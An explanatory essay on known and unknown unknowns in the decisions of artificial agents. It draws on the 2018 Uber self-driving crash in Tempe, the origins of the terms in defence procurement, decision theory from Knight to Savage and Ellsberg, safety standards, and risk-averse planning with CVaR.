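# Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in the decisions of artificial agents

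## The two kinds of unknown and how they depend on a model

An artificial agent, such as a delivery robot or the software that drives a car, uses a model of its surroundings to choose its actions, and any model leaves out most of the world. A known unknown is something in the model whose value the agent does not know, such as how crowded the next corridor is. An unknown unknown is something that matters to the decision but is not in the model. Probability theory offers well-tested methods for handling known unknowns but much less for unknown unknowns, because an agent cannot assign a probability to something it cannot represent.

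Both kinds of unknown played a part in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. A Volvo running experimental self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. Its account, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), begins 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar first detected the woman.

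The software sorted each object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and predicted its path from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to move along the lane. The software gave an "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its recent positions. The woman's class changed repeatedly among vehicle, bicycle and "other", so the software predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do in case of a false alarm, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

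The class of the object ahead was a known unknown, because the software had a list of candidates that included the right one, although it never picked it. The possibility that a person might intend to cross away from a crosswalk was not, because no such goal was on any list. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same inquiry. The investigators added that the software might still have predicted a crossing from the woman's measured movement if it had classed her as a pedestrian throughout. It could represent her motion, but not an intention to jaywalk. The missing goal does not fully explain the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed the company's inadequate safety risk assessment among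 the contributing factors.

### What a model contains

Here, a model consists of the variables, possible values, actions and probabilities that an agent uses to represent its situation. A variable is any feature that can take different values. Each combination of values is one situation, or state, and the state space is the set of all states that the model can describe. A state's probability is how strongly the agent expects it, and the probabilities of all states add up to 1.

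A robot that carries medicines and samples around a hospital might have a model with one variable for corridor congestion (clear, busy or blocked) and another for battery charge (high, medium or low). The model's state space then has nine states. The hospital's cleaners polish the floors, and the robot's wheels slip when the polish is fresh, but the model has no variable for the floor.

Say the robot gives a corridor a probability of 0.6 of being clear, 0.3 of being busy and 0.1 of being blocked. Congestion is then a known unknown. The three numbers add up to 1, leaving no probability for a slippery floor. The robot has left a slippery floor off its list of possibilities, whereas an agent that assigns an event a probability of zero has listed it and ruled it out, perhaps wrongly.

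The robot's calculations also give no sign of the omission. Suppose the robot infers congestion from how long it takes to get through a corridor, and that slow trips happen 10% of the time in clear corridors, 60% in busy ones and 90% in blocked ones. A polished floor now slows it down in an empty corridor. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching chance of a slow trip gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.33, gives updated probabilities of about 18% for clear, 55% for busy and 27% for blocked. The arithmetic is correct, but it leads the robot to the false conclusion that the corridor is probably busy. Updating only moves probability among the possibilities already in the model, so the robot treats the delay caused by the floor as evidence of a crowd. Something similar happened in Tempe, where the self-driving car made its predictions as if a person crossing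 the road were traffic in the next lane.

Besides a whole variable, the robot's model may lack a value (a corridor that is closed for building work), an action (asking a porter for help) or an outcome (a sample that spoils on the way). It seems better to keep the term "unknown unknowns" for omissions that matter to a decision. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) uses it more broadly, for the aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture. Taken literally, that would include the colour of the hospital's walls, which makes no difference to any delivery.

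### Whose unknown, and when

Whether something is a known unknown or an unknown unknown depends on a particular agent's model at a particular time. The cleaners know the polishing rota, and the robot's designers may know it too and may have left it out because it seemed minor. The floor's condition is still an unknown unknown for the robot until an engineer adds a variable for it, with the values dry and polished. The floor's condition then becomes a known unknown if the robot still can't tell which value is correct, and the model has 18 states instead of nine.

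Uber and its operators in Tempe knew that pedestrians jaywalk. The company had trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which crossed where they should not. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves, and the fleet had covered the route of the crash about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber added crossing away from a crosswalk to the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. It is hard to say how much the new goal contributed, because the same version also kept an object's past positions when its class changed. The result also comes from Uber's own simulation.

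In the conference slides *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) draws these relations as four nested regions. The innermost is the task, the space of problems an agent has to handle to do its job. The task is inside the modelled universe, which is everything the system's features can represent, and the modelled universe is inside the known universe, which is everything the designer knows. The possible universe contains the other three and presumably has no bound.

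Dietterich's own example is an image classifier for judging the health of streams from the insects that live in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds, and the classifier learned to tell these apart with about 90% accuracy. The United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a field sample may also contain leaves and trash. The designers knew about the other species and the debris, but the classifier had no way to represent them. Dietterich counts it as a narrow system, one in which the modelled universe and the task coincide. That is true only of the task as the designers wrote it down, because assessing a real stream also involves dealing with the other species and the debris.

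What anyone can do about an omission depends on whether the thing left out is already known. Polished floors and jaywalkers are outside the modelled universe but inside the known one, so a designer can find them by asking the right people. The NTSB accordingly treated pedestrians crossing midblock as a risk that the company should have anticipated. Covid in a chest X-ray, one of Dietterich's examples of novelty, was outside the known universe before the disease appeared, so the designers of a diagnostic system could not have learned about it by asking anyone.

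The picture fits less well with foundation models, the very large networks that learn from as much data as their builders can gather. Dietterich treats their modelled universe as almost as large as the known universe, but warns that what they have learned may be unreliable. No designer knows everything in that data, so for these systems "known" has to mean something like "recorded by somebody", which is much looser than "known to the people responsible for the machine".

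### Three distinctions that it resembles

People often confuse the difference between known and unknown unknowns with other ways of classifying uncertainty. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic, or reducible, when more information would remove it. The robot's uncertainty about its battery is epistemic because a better meter would resolve it. Whether a visitor will step out of the lift in ten minutes' time is, for practical purposes, irreducible, or aleatory. Both are known unknowns because the robot's model includes battery charge and congestion. The polished floor is missing from the model, so the robot has no reason to ask about it, even though one question to a cleaner would be enough to find out. Some engineers use a separate word for such gaps. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call uncertainty "ontological" when it comes from conditions that a system's designers did not consider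 and its specification therefore omits.

An agent can face a known unknown whether or not it knows the probabilities. The robot may know from a year of logs how often the main corridor is busy, but have no such data for a newly opened wing. The economist Frank Knight emphasized this difference, and it does affect how an agent should choose. But even in the new wing, the robot can list the possibilities as clear, busy and blocked, though it has no probabilities for them.

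Confusing unknown unknowns with rare events probably does the most harm. If the robot's model includes a fire alarm that shuts every corridor once in five years, the alarm is a known unknown with a very small probability. The polished floor is missing from the model, yet it may occur every night. Rueß and Burton join the two ideas when they characterise open environments by "edge cases" or "black swans" and identify these with conditions previously unknown or even unknowable. The confusion is understandable, since designers are more likely to overlook something that seldom happens. In Tempe, however, the behaviour that the design left out was a routine sight on the road. The remedies also differ. Collecting more of the same data helps with a rare event because it improves the estimate of a small probability. It does not by itself add a variable or a value to the model, and some 50,000 passes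 along the route did not give the software a new goal for pedestrians.

### Why no model is complete

Dietterich gives two reasons why a better model cannot get rid of all unknown unknowns: nobody can model everything, and it would be a bad idea to try.

Artificial intelligence researchers have long called this impossibility the qualification problem. No one can list every condition that must hold for an action to work. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery, sound components and a tailpipe with no potato in it. *Circumscription*, a 1980 paper by McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, illustrates the problem with an older puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A standard solution describes each situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats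 on the starting bank, which allows at most 32 combinations. McCarthy then imagines a listener who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When told that there is no bridge, the listener suggests a helicopter, and later objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The three numbers cannot describe any of these possibilities, and no one could finish ruling them out one at a time.

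McCarthy answered with circumscription, a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. A program that applies it assumes that the only obstacles are those it can derive from its facts. If those facts don't imply a leak, the program plans as though the boat were sound, and it withdraws that conclusion when someone adds a fact about a leak. McCarthy noted that this assumption is a convention in a puzzle, but on a real river bank it is a hypothesis that may be false. He also considered the suggestion to use probabilities instead and treat a bridge as merely improbable. His reply nearly states the distinction between known and unknown unknowns in the language of logic. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they set up any space of outcomes in which a bridge or a sea monster could have a probability.

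The ramification problem, as Dietterich states it, is that nobody can enumerate all the consequences of an action. Logicians usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* presents it as the difficulty of handling indirect effects, and gives the example of a suitcase that opens when both of its locks are open. If the left lock is already open and someone opens the right one, the suitcase opens too, but a program that assumes things stay as they are unless an action directly changes them will wrongly treat it as still shut. The model in this example has every variable it needs, and the error is in the reasoning. Only Dietterich's broader version supports the conclusion that models must be incomplete.

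He argues that a complete model would be undesirable because of the data it would need. In his rough summary of learning theory, the error rate is proportional to the model's complexity divided by the amount of training data. If the robot needs 50 trips in each state to estimate its travel times, it needs 450 trips for nine states. Adding ten more two-valued variables, for wet paint, open fire doors and the like, multiplies the number of states by 1,024 and raises the number of trips to 460,800. That figure is an upper extreme, because a model that applied what it learned in one state to similar states would need far fewer trips, but it would still need more data as variables were added. Foundation models face the same trade-off and manage it with training data on a scale that a hospital robot's own trips could never supply.

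Dietterich also divides the history of his field into periods using these categories. On his account, researchers worked on known knowns from 1958 to 1984: proving theorems, playing chess and planning in worlds that the program could observe completely, where any uncertainty came from unfinished computation. From about 1980 they turned to known unknowns, and medical diagnosis was a typical problem. Judea Pearl and others developed practical methods for representing a joint probability distribution over many uncertain variables and updating it on observations. In 2016 Dietterich believed that a third period, of unknown unknowns, had begun.

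This is a plausible description of where most of the effort went. It is less convincing as a sequence of discoveries, because McCarthy's paper falls within the period of known knowns, and in it he traces the qualification problem back to a program he had proposed in 1960. Dietterich's case for urgency depends more on where the systems were going to be used. He named self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons, where an omission from a model can kill people or lose a great deal of money.

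## Origins in defence procurement, decision analysis and risk management

American engineers and officials brought the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" into regular use in the 1960s, during a long argument about why weapons cost more than planned. The Pentagon wanted firms to agree a price before they had finished developing a weapon. The firms replied that no one could price problems they had not foreseen.

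### Two kinds of technical problem

Hudson Drake, of the contractor North American Rockwell, made the firms' case in a 1968 study for their trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association. Walter Poole recounts it in *Adapting to Flexible Response* (2013), an official US Defense Department history of weapons buying. Drake held that a contractor could estimate quite precisely the cost of problems it knew about and expected to solve, but not the cost of "unanticipated unknowns", which mattered more. For example, the C-5A, a giant military transport, needed beryllium brakes after the usual carbon or steel ones proved inadequate. An estimator who had priced ordinary brakes would not have budgeted for developing beryllium ones.

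A 1965 Pentagon directive aimed to prevent such surprises by forbidding contracts for engineering development until the basic technology was ready. Drake thought no procedure could guarantee this for a project of any size. Every project the association reviewed had needed substantial technical changes during engineering development.

Lieutenant General William Bunker, deputy commander of the US Army Materiel Command, used the modern pair of terms in the same year. Walter Andrews reported in the *Armed Forces Journal* in December 1968 that Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In a May 1968 lecture, published in the U.S. Army Management School's *Army Management Views* (1968), Bunker complained that analysts kept enlarging their models to take in the whole world until nobody could understand them. He thought a model should isolate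 something so that people can study it, which requires leaving other things out.

The same lecture gives a good example of the consequences. Army analysts compared two helicopters, the large Chinook and the smaller Huey, for carrying troops into an assault. A study using simulated landings found that the Chinook doubled the troops' vulnerability, but statistical analyses of real operations in Vietnam indicated far greater losses with the Huey. Bunker tried to reconcile the studies and failed. At least one of them was wrong, but the disagreement did not show whether the error was a bad number or a missing variable. He concluded that the Army's Chief of Staff could rely on neither, and might have to commission a third analysis or go ahead with the operation and see what happened.

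A 1963 study by RAND, a think tank that did not sell weapons, supports Drake's claim that plans rarely survive development. Of the Air Force's six most recent fighters, four had ended up with different engines than planned, three with different electronics and five with substantially modified airframes.

Some overruns had more ordinary causes, however. Between June 1966 and January 1968, the estimated cost of the Mark II, a radar and navigation system for the F-111 aircraft, rose from $425 million to $1.09 billion. The contractor was Autonetics, a division of Drake's employer. William George, an official in the Pentagon comptroller's organisation, checked the usual explanations in May 1968 and could not find some of them, including major unexpected problems. He gave more weight to a hurried contract, overlapping development and production, and unrealistic ideas of the final cost on both sides.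 An overrun is therefore weak evidence of an unknown unknown, and a firm that has bid too low has a strong incentive to report one.

### From aerospace slang to a Pentagon briefing

The phrase "unknown unknowns" is probably older than its use in procurement. In *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Lighter (2011) gives a possible example from a 1950 social work journal but could not confirm the source. The chemist Melvin Calvin spoke of the "unknown unknown" in a 1962 commencement address. The weapons industry gave the distinction a practical use, because a contract has to specify who pays for each kind of problem. Lighter's earliest confirmed example, from a 1969 Senate hearing, concerns the difficulty of fixing production prices before engineering development is complete.

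By then the industry had nicknamed unwelcome unknown unknowns "unk-unks". In August 1969, when Lockheed was building the C-5A, *Fortune* ran the headline "For Lockheed, Everything's Coming Up Unk-Unks". The following March *Time* reported that aerospace men had "a severe case" of them, according to the Double-Tongued Dictionary's entry for *unk-unk*. The meaning later loosened. The same entry quotes the *New York Times* of December 1980, which described "unk-unk" as an old Navy term and applied it to a cabinet nominee with no evident qualifications, although his ability was plainly in question and therefore a known unknown.

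The term was also current at NASA, and it appears in the record of congressional hearings on the agency's procurement in June 1981. It plausibly reached Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense who made it famous, through NASA. In his 2011 memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalls hearing a variant of it from William Graham, a former NASA administrator, when both served on a commission on ballistic missile threats in the late 1990s. Some intelligence briefers had annoyed the commission's members by treating a lack of information about an activity as proof that it was not happening. Rumsfeld used the terms in a speech in 2000, two years before his well-known 2002 briefing.

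At that briefing, on February 12, 2002, a journalist asked about reports that there was no direct link between Iraq's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and that the last tend to be the difficult ones. The distinction is sound, but it did little to answer the question. Everyone in the room could state the possibility that Iraq was helping terrorists, so it was a known unknown. The foreign missile activity that the briefers had been overconfident about was also a known unknown.

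Rumsfeld's chief example of an unknown unknown is the hijackings of September 11, 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks reported that parts of the government had imagined hijacked aircraft being used as weapons, so whether the example fits depends on whose knowledge is meant. Rumsfeld also credits the economist Thomas Schelling, who blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on a "poverty of expectations". Schelling warned planners against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, a distinction close to the one between leaving a possibility off a list and giving it a low probability.

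Some accounts trace the idea to the Johari window, a grid that the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised in 1955. It sorts facts about a person's behaviour and motives by whether the person knows them and whether other people do. Bunker's terms instead concern what a single party has and hasn't thought of. Rumsfeld does not mention the window among his influences, so it is safer to treat it as a similar idea than as a source.

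### Unknown probabilities and small worlds

People who used the terms disagreed about what a known unknown was. Drake thought contractors could estimate the cost of the problems they anticipated fairly exactly. In evidence to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining in 1979, the engineer E. D'Appolonia defined known unknowns as conditions that people can anticipate but not quantify. Two books published in 1921 had already examined the difference between anticipating an outcome and quantifying it.

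Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* tries to explain why competition does not eliminate profit. A champagne producer loses some bottles to bursting, but the share that bursts is steady, so he can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this measurable kind of uncertainty "risk". A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no record of similar cases to rely on, because his situation is too unusual to group with others. He can only form an estimate and judge how far to trust it. Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for such cases and argued that profit is the reward for bearing it. The manufacturer still knows that demand may fill the new capacity or fall short of it, so most of Knight's unmeasurable chances are known unknowns.

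John Maynard Keynes made a different distinction in *A Treatise on Probability*. He took probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, and he denied that this degree always has a numerical value. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no fact about whether rain is more likely than not. He also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. Keynes gave drawing a white ball a probability of one half in both cases, but the evidence has more weight for the first urn. Rain and drawing a white ball are possibilities that have already been identified, so his distinctions also apply within a model.

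Leonard Savage came closer to addressing the problem of omissions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory, which underlies most later decision analysis, starts from a list of possible states of the world, the available acts, and the consequence of each act in each state. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, they choose as though they had assigned a probability to every state and a value to every consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected value. Savage conceded that nobody could plan a whole life this way, or even a picnic. People instead apply the theory to "small worlds" that leave out most of the detail.

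Savage's best-known example is about making an omelette. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The small world has two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten, and consequences such as "six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash" are treated as final. In the larger world, the value of the omelette depends on further facts, such as who is hungry and whether the stove works.

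Savage's small world merges situations rather than deleting them. For example, the hospital robot's state "corridor clear" covers clear corridors with either dry or polished floors, and the robot expects the same travel time in both. Merging is harmless if the floor does not affect the consequences, or if the robot's single estimate is a good average for the decision at hand, but it does harm when the best route depends on the floor. Savage saw that a person could obey all his axioms inside a small world and still hold probabilities that conflict with those of the larger one. He had no formula for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. Bunker, who came from the Army, reached much the same view about which models to trust.

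Writers on unknown unknowns often cite Daniel Ellsberg's challenge to Savage, but it concerns a different problem. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for correctly betting on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn, many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

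No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. People seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but later experiments have found the pattern many times.

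The people in Ellsberg's problem know every colour that can come out of the urn and lack only the proportion of black to yellow. An unknown unknown would be a green ball, for which the terms of the bet specify no payment. A theory of how to choose when probabilities are missing still needs a list of outcomes, so the hospital robot cannot learn about the floor from it.

### Reserves, learning and parallel trials

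Project managers set money aside for both known and unknown unknowns. The Project Management Institute, a professional body whose guide many firms follow, distinguishes two reserves. A contingency reserve covers risks the team has identified and is part of the cost baseline, which the team measures its spending against. A management reserve covers unforeseen work that is still within the project's scope. It is part of the overall budget but not the baseline, and the manager normally needs approval to use it.

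Managers calculate the contingency reserve from the risks they have identified. If a hospital installing delivery robots estimates a 20% chance of spending £50,000 on new lift controls and a 50% chance of spending £12,000 on better wireless coverage, the expected cost is £10,000 plus £6,000, or £16,000. Managers can also simulate the whole project to estimate how often costs would exceed the reserve. The management reserve covers surprises but doesn't help anyone find them. Because managers can't list these risks in advance, they usually base the size of this reserve on past overruns or a customary percentage.

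That freedom makes a reserve hard to audit. The audit office of the US Congress reviewed NASA's Space Telescope, later named Hubble, and urged the agency to disclose how much reserve its estimate contained and how it was using the money (GAO, 1980). The estimate also left out civil service salaries, studies and support costs, and inflation, which would have brought the total to about $2.2 billion. Those costs were expected, and reserve money spent on them is no longer available for unknown unknowns.

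In *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (2002), Michael Pich, Christoph Loch and Arnoud De Meyer model a project as a payoff that depends on the state of the world and on a sequence of actions. Their advice on how to run a project depends on whether the team knows enough about both. If the team can list the events that matter and predict the effects of its actions, it should plan a response to each event in advance, which they call "instructionism". A team that lacks such a list should choose either "learning", which means watching for surprises and revising the plan as they appear, or "selectionism", which means running several solutions in parallel and keeping the best. Parallel trials also suit projects with so many interacting parts that nobody can calculate the best design, even if every part is familiar.

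Their argument is mathematical and does not include a test on real projects. The weapons programmes of the 1960s offer some rough evidence. The Air Force often prepared for production before development was complete, and so relied on the plan being right. Convair did this with the F-102 interceptor, and when drag kept the aircraft below the speed of sound, the firm had to throw away 20,000 of its 30,000 tools. Richard Stubbing, a federal budget official, reviewed the electronics of 12 fighters, bombers and missiles at the end of the decade. He rated nine programmes as high-risk, and six of those fell far below expectations. The successes included the Sidewinder missile, whose developers had explored parallel approaches to its main components, and the F-4 Phantom, the only one of the group that had won a competition between prototypes. Both also had more time than the failures, so the comparison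 doesn't show how much trying alternatives contributed.

The Pentagon also had a reasonable objection to prototypes. In a draft memorandum for the president in December 1966, quoted in the OSD Historical Office history, it argued that some faults stay hidden until a weapon is in mass production or in service. After spending about $2 billion on three naval missiles, the Pentagon had to spend another $350 million correcting faults in those already installed. A trial can reveal only the surprises that its conditions can produce. If a hospital tests its robot only in the afternoon, for example, it will not learn how the robot moves on the floors just after cleaners polish them at midnight.

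### Nuclear plants and automated vehicles

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessments to calculate how often a chain of failures might damage a nuclear plant's reactor core. These assessments combine thousands of possible failures, but they can always leave something out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, NUREG-1855 (2009, revised 2017), distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers such as the failure rate of a pump. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as the behaviour of a pump's seals when they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the assessment omits.

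The guidance treats omissions differently according to whether the analysts are aware of them. If they have knowingly left out a contributor to risk, such as fires or earthquakes, they can calculate a pessimistic upper limit on its effect. If that limit is too small to change the decision, they may leave the contributor out. Otherwise, they must analyse it properly or restrict the decision to what the assessment covers. Analysts can't calculate a limit for a contributor that nobody has recognised, so the commission relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring of the plant's performance. These precautions are more important because people are poor at noticing gaps in a diagram of possible causes, as psychologists found in a well-known experiment with fault trees.

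Car makers face a related problem. Traditional safety engineering, as Rueß and Burton describe it, looked mainly for malfunctions, such as a broken component or a software bug. But an automated car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, if the design does not suit the situation. The international standard ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (2022), covers such hazards. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and change the design, or restrict where the car may drive, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios. When they find one, it becomes a known scenario that they can work on.

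The search combines analysis, simulation with varied conditions, and long periods of driving on real roads. Driving is especially useful because it can put an upper bound on the total danger from scenarios that nobody has imagined. If hazardous events occur at random about once in a million kilometres, the chance of driving three million kilometres without one is e⁻³, or about 5%. A clean record over that distance is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower, whatever the causes might be. The evidence holds only for roads, weather and software like those in the test, and only if the observers would recognise a hazardous event. It also does not describe the scenarios that remain.

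Rueß and Burton consider a mathematical proof of safety for an emergency braking system. The proof uses a set S of situations that engineers know to be safe. The system passes if, from any situation in S, its actions always lead to another situation in S. Such a proof would cover every situation in S without any driving, but it would not cover a situation that the engineers could not describe.

In ISO 21448, a scenario is "unknown" if the developers don't know about it, whether or not the car's model can represent it. In Tempe, the company knew about jaywalking, so by the standard's categories it was a known hazardous scenario, even though the software could not represent jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal. Conversely, the software's model may include low sun, a wet road and a white lorry, yet nobody may have considered the three together. The combination is then an unknown scenario for the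 developers but not an unknown unknown for the car, because its model includes all three elements.

### The four-cell grid and whether two classes are enough

Rumsfeld named three categories, and commentators soon filled in a fourth. The usual grid crosses awareness of a matter with knowledge of it. For the hospital robot it looks like this:

| | The robot's model includes the matter | The robot's model omits it |
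|---|---|---|
| **The answer is available** | Known known: the battery is full, and the meter is reliable | Unknown known: the cleaning rota is on the hospital's network, but the robot's planner never reads it |
| **The answer is not available** | Known unknown: how crowded the next corridor is | Unknown unknown: the cleaners polish a floor without telling anyone or recording it |

"Unknown known" has no settled meaning. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek used it in 2004 for beliefs that people hold but refuse to acknowledge, and argued that the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib showed these to be the greater danger in Iraq. In Errol Morris's documentary *The Unknown Known* (2013), Rumsfeld defines it first as something you think you know but do not, and later as something you know without realising it. False beliefs and unused knowledge need different remedies. The table uses the term to mean unused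 knowledge, the sense that is easiest to apply to a machine.

The fourth cell supports the objection that one class of unknown unknowns is too few. When the robot picks a route, the planner has no variable for a rota on the network or for a floor that nobody has recorded, so both count as unknown unknowns. The rota is much easier to deal with, though, because its omission would be easier to find.

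Ranga Ramasesh and Tyson Browning built a theory on that difference in *A conceptual framework for tackling knowable unknown unknowns in project management* (2014). They set aside surprises that no one could have foreseen and proposed six factors to explain why teams miss the others. Complexity means many parts that affect one another, while complicatedness is how hard the project is for a particular observer to understand. Dynamism is the rate at which things change, and equivocality is information that people can read in several ways. Mindlessness is a habit of ignoring or filtering out signals, the opposite of the alertness that researchers admire in high-reliability organisations. Project pathologies are faults such as scattered expertise, unclear responsibilities and a culture that punishes people for reporting bad news.

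Ramasesh and Browning drew these factors from earlier research and practitioners' experience. They present the links as propositions for others to test, and did not measure how much each factor contributes. In *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, Browning suggests that many unknown unknowns, perhaps most, were knowable in advance. He points to investigations of space shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks, which commonly find that somebody knew something crucial that never reached the people in charge.

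The pattern is real, but it cannot support an estimate like "most". Investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they know which memo mattered. Nobody investigates the projects where a similar memo was a false alarm. Whether a problem was "knowable" also depends on what a search would have cost. An early test could perhaps have exposed the problem with the C-5A's ordinary brakes, but only if someone had doubted them enough to pay for it.

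## Choosing under uncertainty that the model contains

Once a variable is in an agent's model, the agent can compare its actions across the variable's possible values. It can also decide whether to find out the true value before acting. Suppose the hospital robot can take either of two corridors, and its congestion variable has only two values. Corridor A takes 4 minutes if it is clear and 10 if it is congested, and the robot assigns congestion a probability of 0.3. Corridor B is longer but never congested, so it always takes 6 minutes.

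The standard rule, as in Savage's theory, is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If every minute of delay is equally bad, the robot should choose the corridor with the lowest average time. Corridor A averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 minutes and corridor B takes 6, so it should take A.

### What it is worth to look first

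Suppose a camera can show the robot whether corridor A is congested. The robot would then take A when it is clear and B when it is not, for an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 minutes. The difference, 5.8 − 4.6 = 1.2 minutes, is the value of information about congestion. The robot should consult the camera if that takes a few seconds, but not make a two-minute detour to look for itself.

Information has value only if it might change the choice. If corridor B took 11 minutes, the robot would take A whatever the camera showed, and the camera would have no value.

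Programs that diagnose faults or diseases use the same calculation to decide which test to run next. Dietterich also describes a more cautious rule from Adnan Darwiche and his collaborators, which picks the test most likely to produce a diagnosis that further tests would not overturn. The rule covers only further tests that are already in the program's model.

### Guarding against the worst outcomes

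A choice with a good average outcome can still sometimes turn out terribly. In one of Dietterich's examples, a conservation plan might have a good expected result even though the species dies out in a quarter of cases. To avoid such results, an agent can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where the designer chooses α.

At α = 10%, the robot's choice reverses. Corridor A is congested on 30% of trips, so the worst 10% of trips all take 10 minutes, against 6 for corridor B. The robot prefers B at any α below 90%. At 90%, the corridors tie, because the worst 90% of trips through A are the 30% that take 10 minutes and another 60% that take 4, which average exactly 6. The threshold is this high because the two corridors have nearly equal mean times.

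Guarding against bad outcomes can make very good ones less likely. Dietterich illustrates this with two distributions of total reward, where higher is better. Under an ordinary policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state), the worst 10% of outcomes averaged 3.06. The policy that maximised this average, called the CVaR, raised it to 3.94 but greatly reduced the chance of a very high reward.

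It can also remove the reason to look first. With the camera, the worst 10% of the robot's trips would still take 6 minutes, the same as if it always took B. Judged by CVaR at 10%, the camera therefore has no value, even though it would shorten the average trip by 1.4 minutes compared with always taking B.

Journeys with several decisions are harder to plan, because the best choice at a junction may depend on how late the robot already is. A plan that minimises CVaR at the outset may no longer do so from halfway along, even if the plan allowed for everything that has happened since. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), which concerns route planning for planetary rovers, calls this a lack of time consistency.

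### An adversary with a limited budget

CVaR is calculated as if the model's probabilities were correct. It guards against bad luck, but also against some errors in those probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves this for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The proof considers an adversary who tries to make the agent do badly by multiplying the probability of each transition. The resulting probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the multipliers along any path must not exceed a budget, η. The agent's expected cost against the worst such adversary equals the CVaR of its cost at α = 1/η under the original probabilities.

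With a budget of 2, for example, the adversary can raise the probability of congestion in corridor A from 0.3 to 0.6, which makes the average time 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 minutes. The worst half of the original trips, made up of the 30% that take 10 minutes and another 20% that take 4, also averages 7.6 minutes. The two averages are equal because the adversary raises the average most by shifting as much probability as it can to the slowest trips. With a budget of η, it can multiply their probability by η, so the worst 1/η of the original distribution becomes the whole of the new one.

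The budget covers the entire journey, so the adversary can't make the worst happen at every step. With a budget of 10, it can double three probabilities along a path (2³ = 8) but not four (2⁴ = 16). Older methods of robust planning often allowed the worst at each step, which Chow and colleagues consider very conservative. An adversary that could double one transition in each of ten corridors would make the path through them 1,024 times as likely.

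The theorem gives the value of a cautious policy, but finding the best one is a separate problem. Chow and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the journey and tracks how much risk the agent still has to allow for. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows by counterexample that this algorithm can return the wrong policy, however finely it divides the levels of risk. In effect, the algorithm lets the agent choose an action after seeing how the adversary has split the budget, so the value it calculates can be higher than any real policy achieves. The theorem and the method of calculating the CVaR of a fixed policy are still correct.

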